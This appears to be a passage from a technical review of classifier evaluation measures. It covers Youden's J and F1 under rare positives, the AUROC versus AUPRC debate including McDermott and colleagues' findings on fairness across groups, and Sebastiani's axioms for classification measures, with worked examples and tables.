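A classifier can have a high J even when most of its flags are wrong. The one in the prevalence table has a J of 0.85 at every prevalence, but 98% of its flags are false when one item in 1,000 is positive. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, give the example of a classifier that recognises 99% of fraudulent card payments and 99% of legitimate ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the payments it flags are legitimate. For the staff who investigate those payments, the F1 of 0.165 describes the result better than the balanced accuracy does.

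Using J to choose a threshold makes the problem worse. Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold with the highest J, but Van Calster and colleagues consider this inconsistent with decision theory. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, maximizing J means accepting up to 999 more false alarms for each extra true positive, because there are 999 negatives for every positive. A user who knows the harm of each error can use net benefit instead.

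### AUROC or AUPRC?

The same dispute exists over measures that summarize a whole curve. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not change with prevalence if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does. The classifier with four score groups in the section on thresholds has an AUROC of 0.96 at any prevalence. Its average precision, a common estimate of AUPRC, is 0.95 on balanced data and 0.56 when 1% of items are positive.

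Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that precision-recall plots are more informative than ROC plots when classes are unbalanced. Many researchers now use AUPRC for this reason. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), for example, chooses between classifiers by AUPRC because many abnormalities are rare. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because a small false positive rate can still mean many false alarms.

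McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They set the threshold at the score of each positive in turn and show that

- AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate at these thresholds;
- AUPRC is 1 minus the average of the false positive rate divided by the share of items flagged, multiplied by the share of negatives in the data.

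Near the top of the ranking the classifier has flagged few items, so dividing by that share gives false positives there a large weight.

For example, ten items might be ranked by score, with positives at ranks 2, 3 and 8. A negative is directly above a positive at ranks 1 and 2 and again at ranks 7 and 8. The table shows the effect of swapping either pair.

| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
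|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.667 | 0.514 |
| Ranks 1 and 2 swapped | 0.714 | 0.681 |
| Ranks 7 and 8 swapped | 0.714 | 0.532 |

Both swaps raise AUROC equally, but the one at the top raises average precision about nine times as much. Correcting a mistake with a higher score raises AUPRC more in most useful rankings, because precision falls further down. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, which is slightly too strong. The gain in average precision is proportional to the precision at the positive's old rank divided by the number of items above it, so correcting a lower mistake can raise average precision more if precision rises sharply further down.

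The choice therefore depends on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when only the top of the ranking matters, as in search or choosing a few molecules for expensive drug trials. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, where the serious mistake is giving an ill patient a low score, and for comparing models without a particular use in mind.

AUROC is a better choice than AUPRC for the screening example, but it weights all mistakes equally, so it too gives no extra weight to low-scoring ones. Equal weighting is also not neutral for a user who will look at only the top hundred items. The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC, like Valassi's objection to AUROC, matters only when two ROC curves cross, because otherwise both areas favour the same classifier.

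McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. Members of these groups tend to have higher scores, so more of the mistakes at the top of the ranking involve them. The paper proves that if a model's probabilities are accurate for the lower-prevalence group, and positives in that group become rare enough, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the higher-prevalence group.

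They tested this with simulated groups in which 5% and 1% of people were positive. When they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake raised AUPRC most, the ranking improved much more for the 5% group. When they chose corrections by AUROC instead, both groups improved about equally. In a more realistic version, they tried 15 small random shuffles of the ranking at each step and kept the best one. When they chose by AUPRC, the ranking got worse for the 1% group. The groups had only 100 or 200 members, so the 1% group had only one or two positives.

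The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on four public datasets about income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but when prevalences differed more, models with a high AUPRC were more likely to favour the higher-prevalence group. The correlation between the size of the effect and the difference in prevalence was 0.905, but it was calculated from only eight comparisons.

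The preference for AUPRC has spread partly through careless citation. McDermott and colleagues used a language model to help search over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for unbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

### Sebastiani's axioms

One can also judge measures by listing the properties that any good measure should have, rather than by comparing examples. Sebastiani proposes eight such properties as axioms in *An Axiomatically Derived Measure for the Evaluation of Classification Algorithms* (2015), and F1 fails five of them.

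| Axiom | What it requires | How F1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | Correcting any decision raises the score | A classifier that finds no positives scores 0, however many false alarms it raises |
| Continuity | Small changes in the counts change the score smoothly | With no positives in the data, one false alarm can lower F1 from 1 to 0 |
| Robustness to chance | Random guessing has the same expected score on every test set | A coin toss scores about 0.50 on balanced data and 0.02 at a prevalence of 0.01 |
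| Robustness to imbalance | Flagging everything has a fixed score, and so does flagging nothing | Flagging everything scores 0.667 on balanced data and 0.020 at a prevalence of 0.01 |
| Symmetry | Swapping the labels does not change the score | Swapping can change F1 from 0.974 to 0 |

The other three axioms require a fixed range and a score that is defined whenever it should be. Sebastiani proposes a measure, K, that satisfies all eight. K equals J when both classes are present. If there are no positives, K is twice the specificity minus 1, and if there are no negatives, it is twice the recall minus 1.

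Someone who thinks true negatives should not count would reject symmetry first. Symmetry is a reasonable requirement when both classes matter equally, as when a program decides whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. It is much less reasonable for a search engine, whose users want only the relevant documents. Sebastiani considers symmetry desirable but probably not fundamental.

Robustness to imbalance also conflicts with ignoring true negatives, so rejecting symmetry is not enough. Suppose a classifier finds all 100 positives and raises one false alarm among a million negatives. If true negatives do not affect the score, it must score the same as on a test set where that false alarm is the only negative. On that test set it flags everything, and robustness to imbalance requires a fixed score for any classifier that does so. By the same reasoning, a classifier that finds all 100 positives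 but raises 1,000 false alarms must also get that score. But strict monotonicity requires the classifier with one false alarm to score higher.

No measure that ignores true negatives can therefore satisfy both axioms. Sebastiani's list presupposes that true negatives matter, so it can't be used to decide whether they do. When a search engine returns the same results from a larger collection, F1 should stay the same, although Sebastiani finds it odd that F1 doesn't change when TN becomes a million times larger. A defender of F1 can drop the requirement that flagging everything always gets the same score, and report the F1 for flagging everything, 2q/(1 + q), next to the result.

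The failures of monotonicity and continuity are harder to dismiss, although they occur only when a classifier finds no positives or the data contain none. In Reuters-21578, a standard collection of news stories for testing text classifiers, 25 of the 115 commonly used classes have no positives in the test set. If a classifier correctly flags nothing in those classes, some researchers set F1 to 1 for each class and others set it to 0. That choice changes macro-F1 by 0.217, and according to Sebastiani most papers do not report which convention they used.
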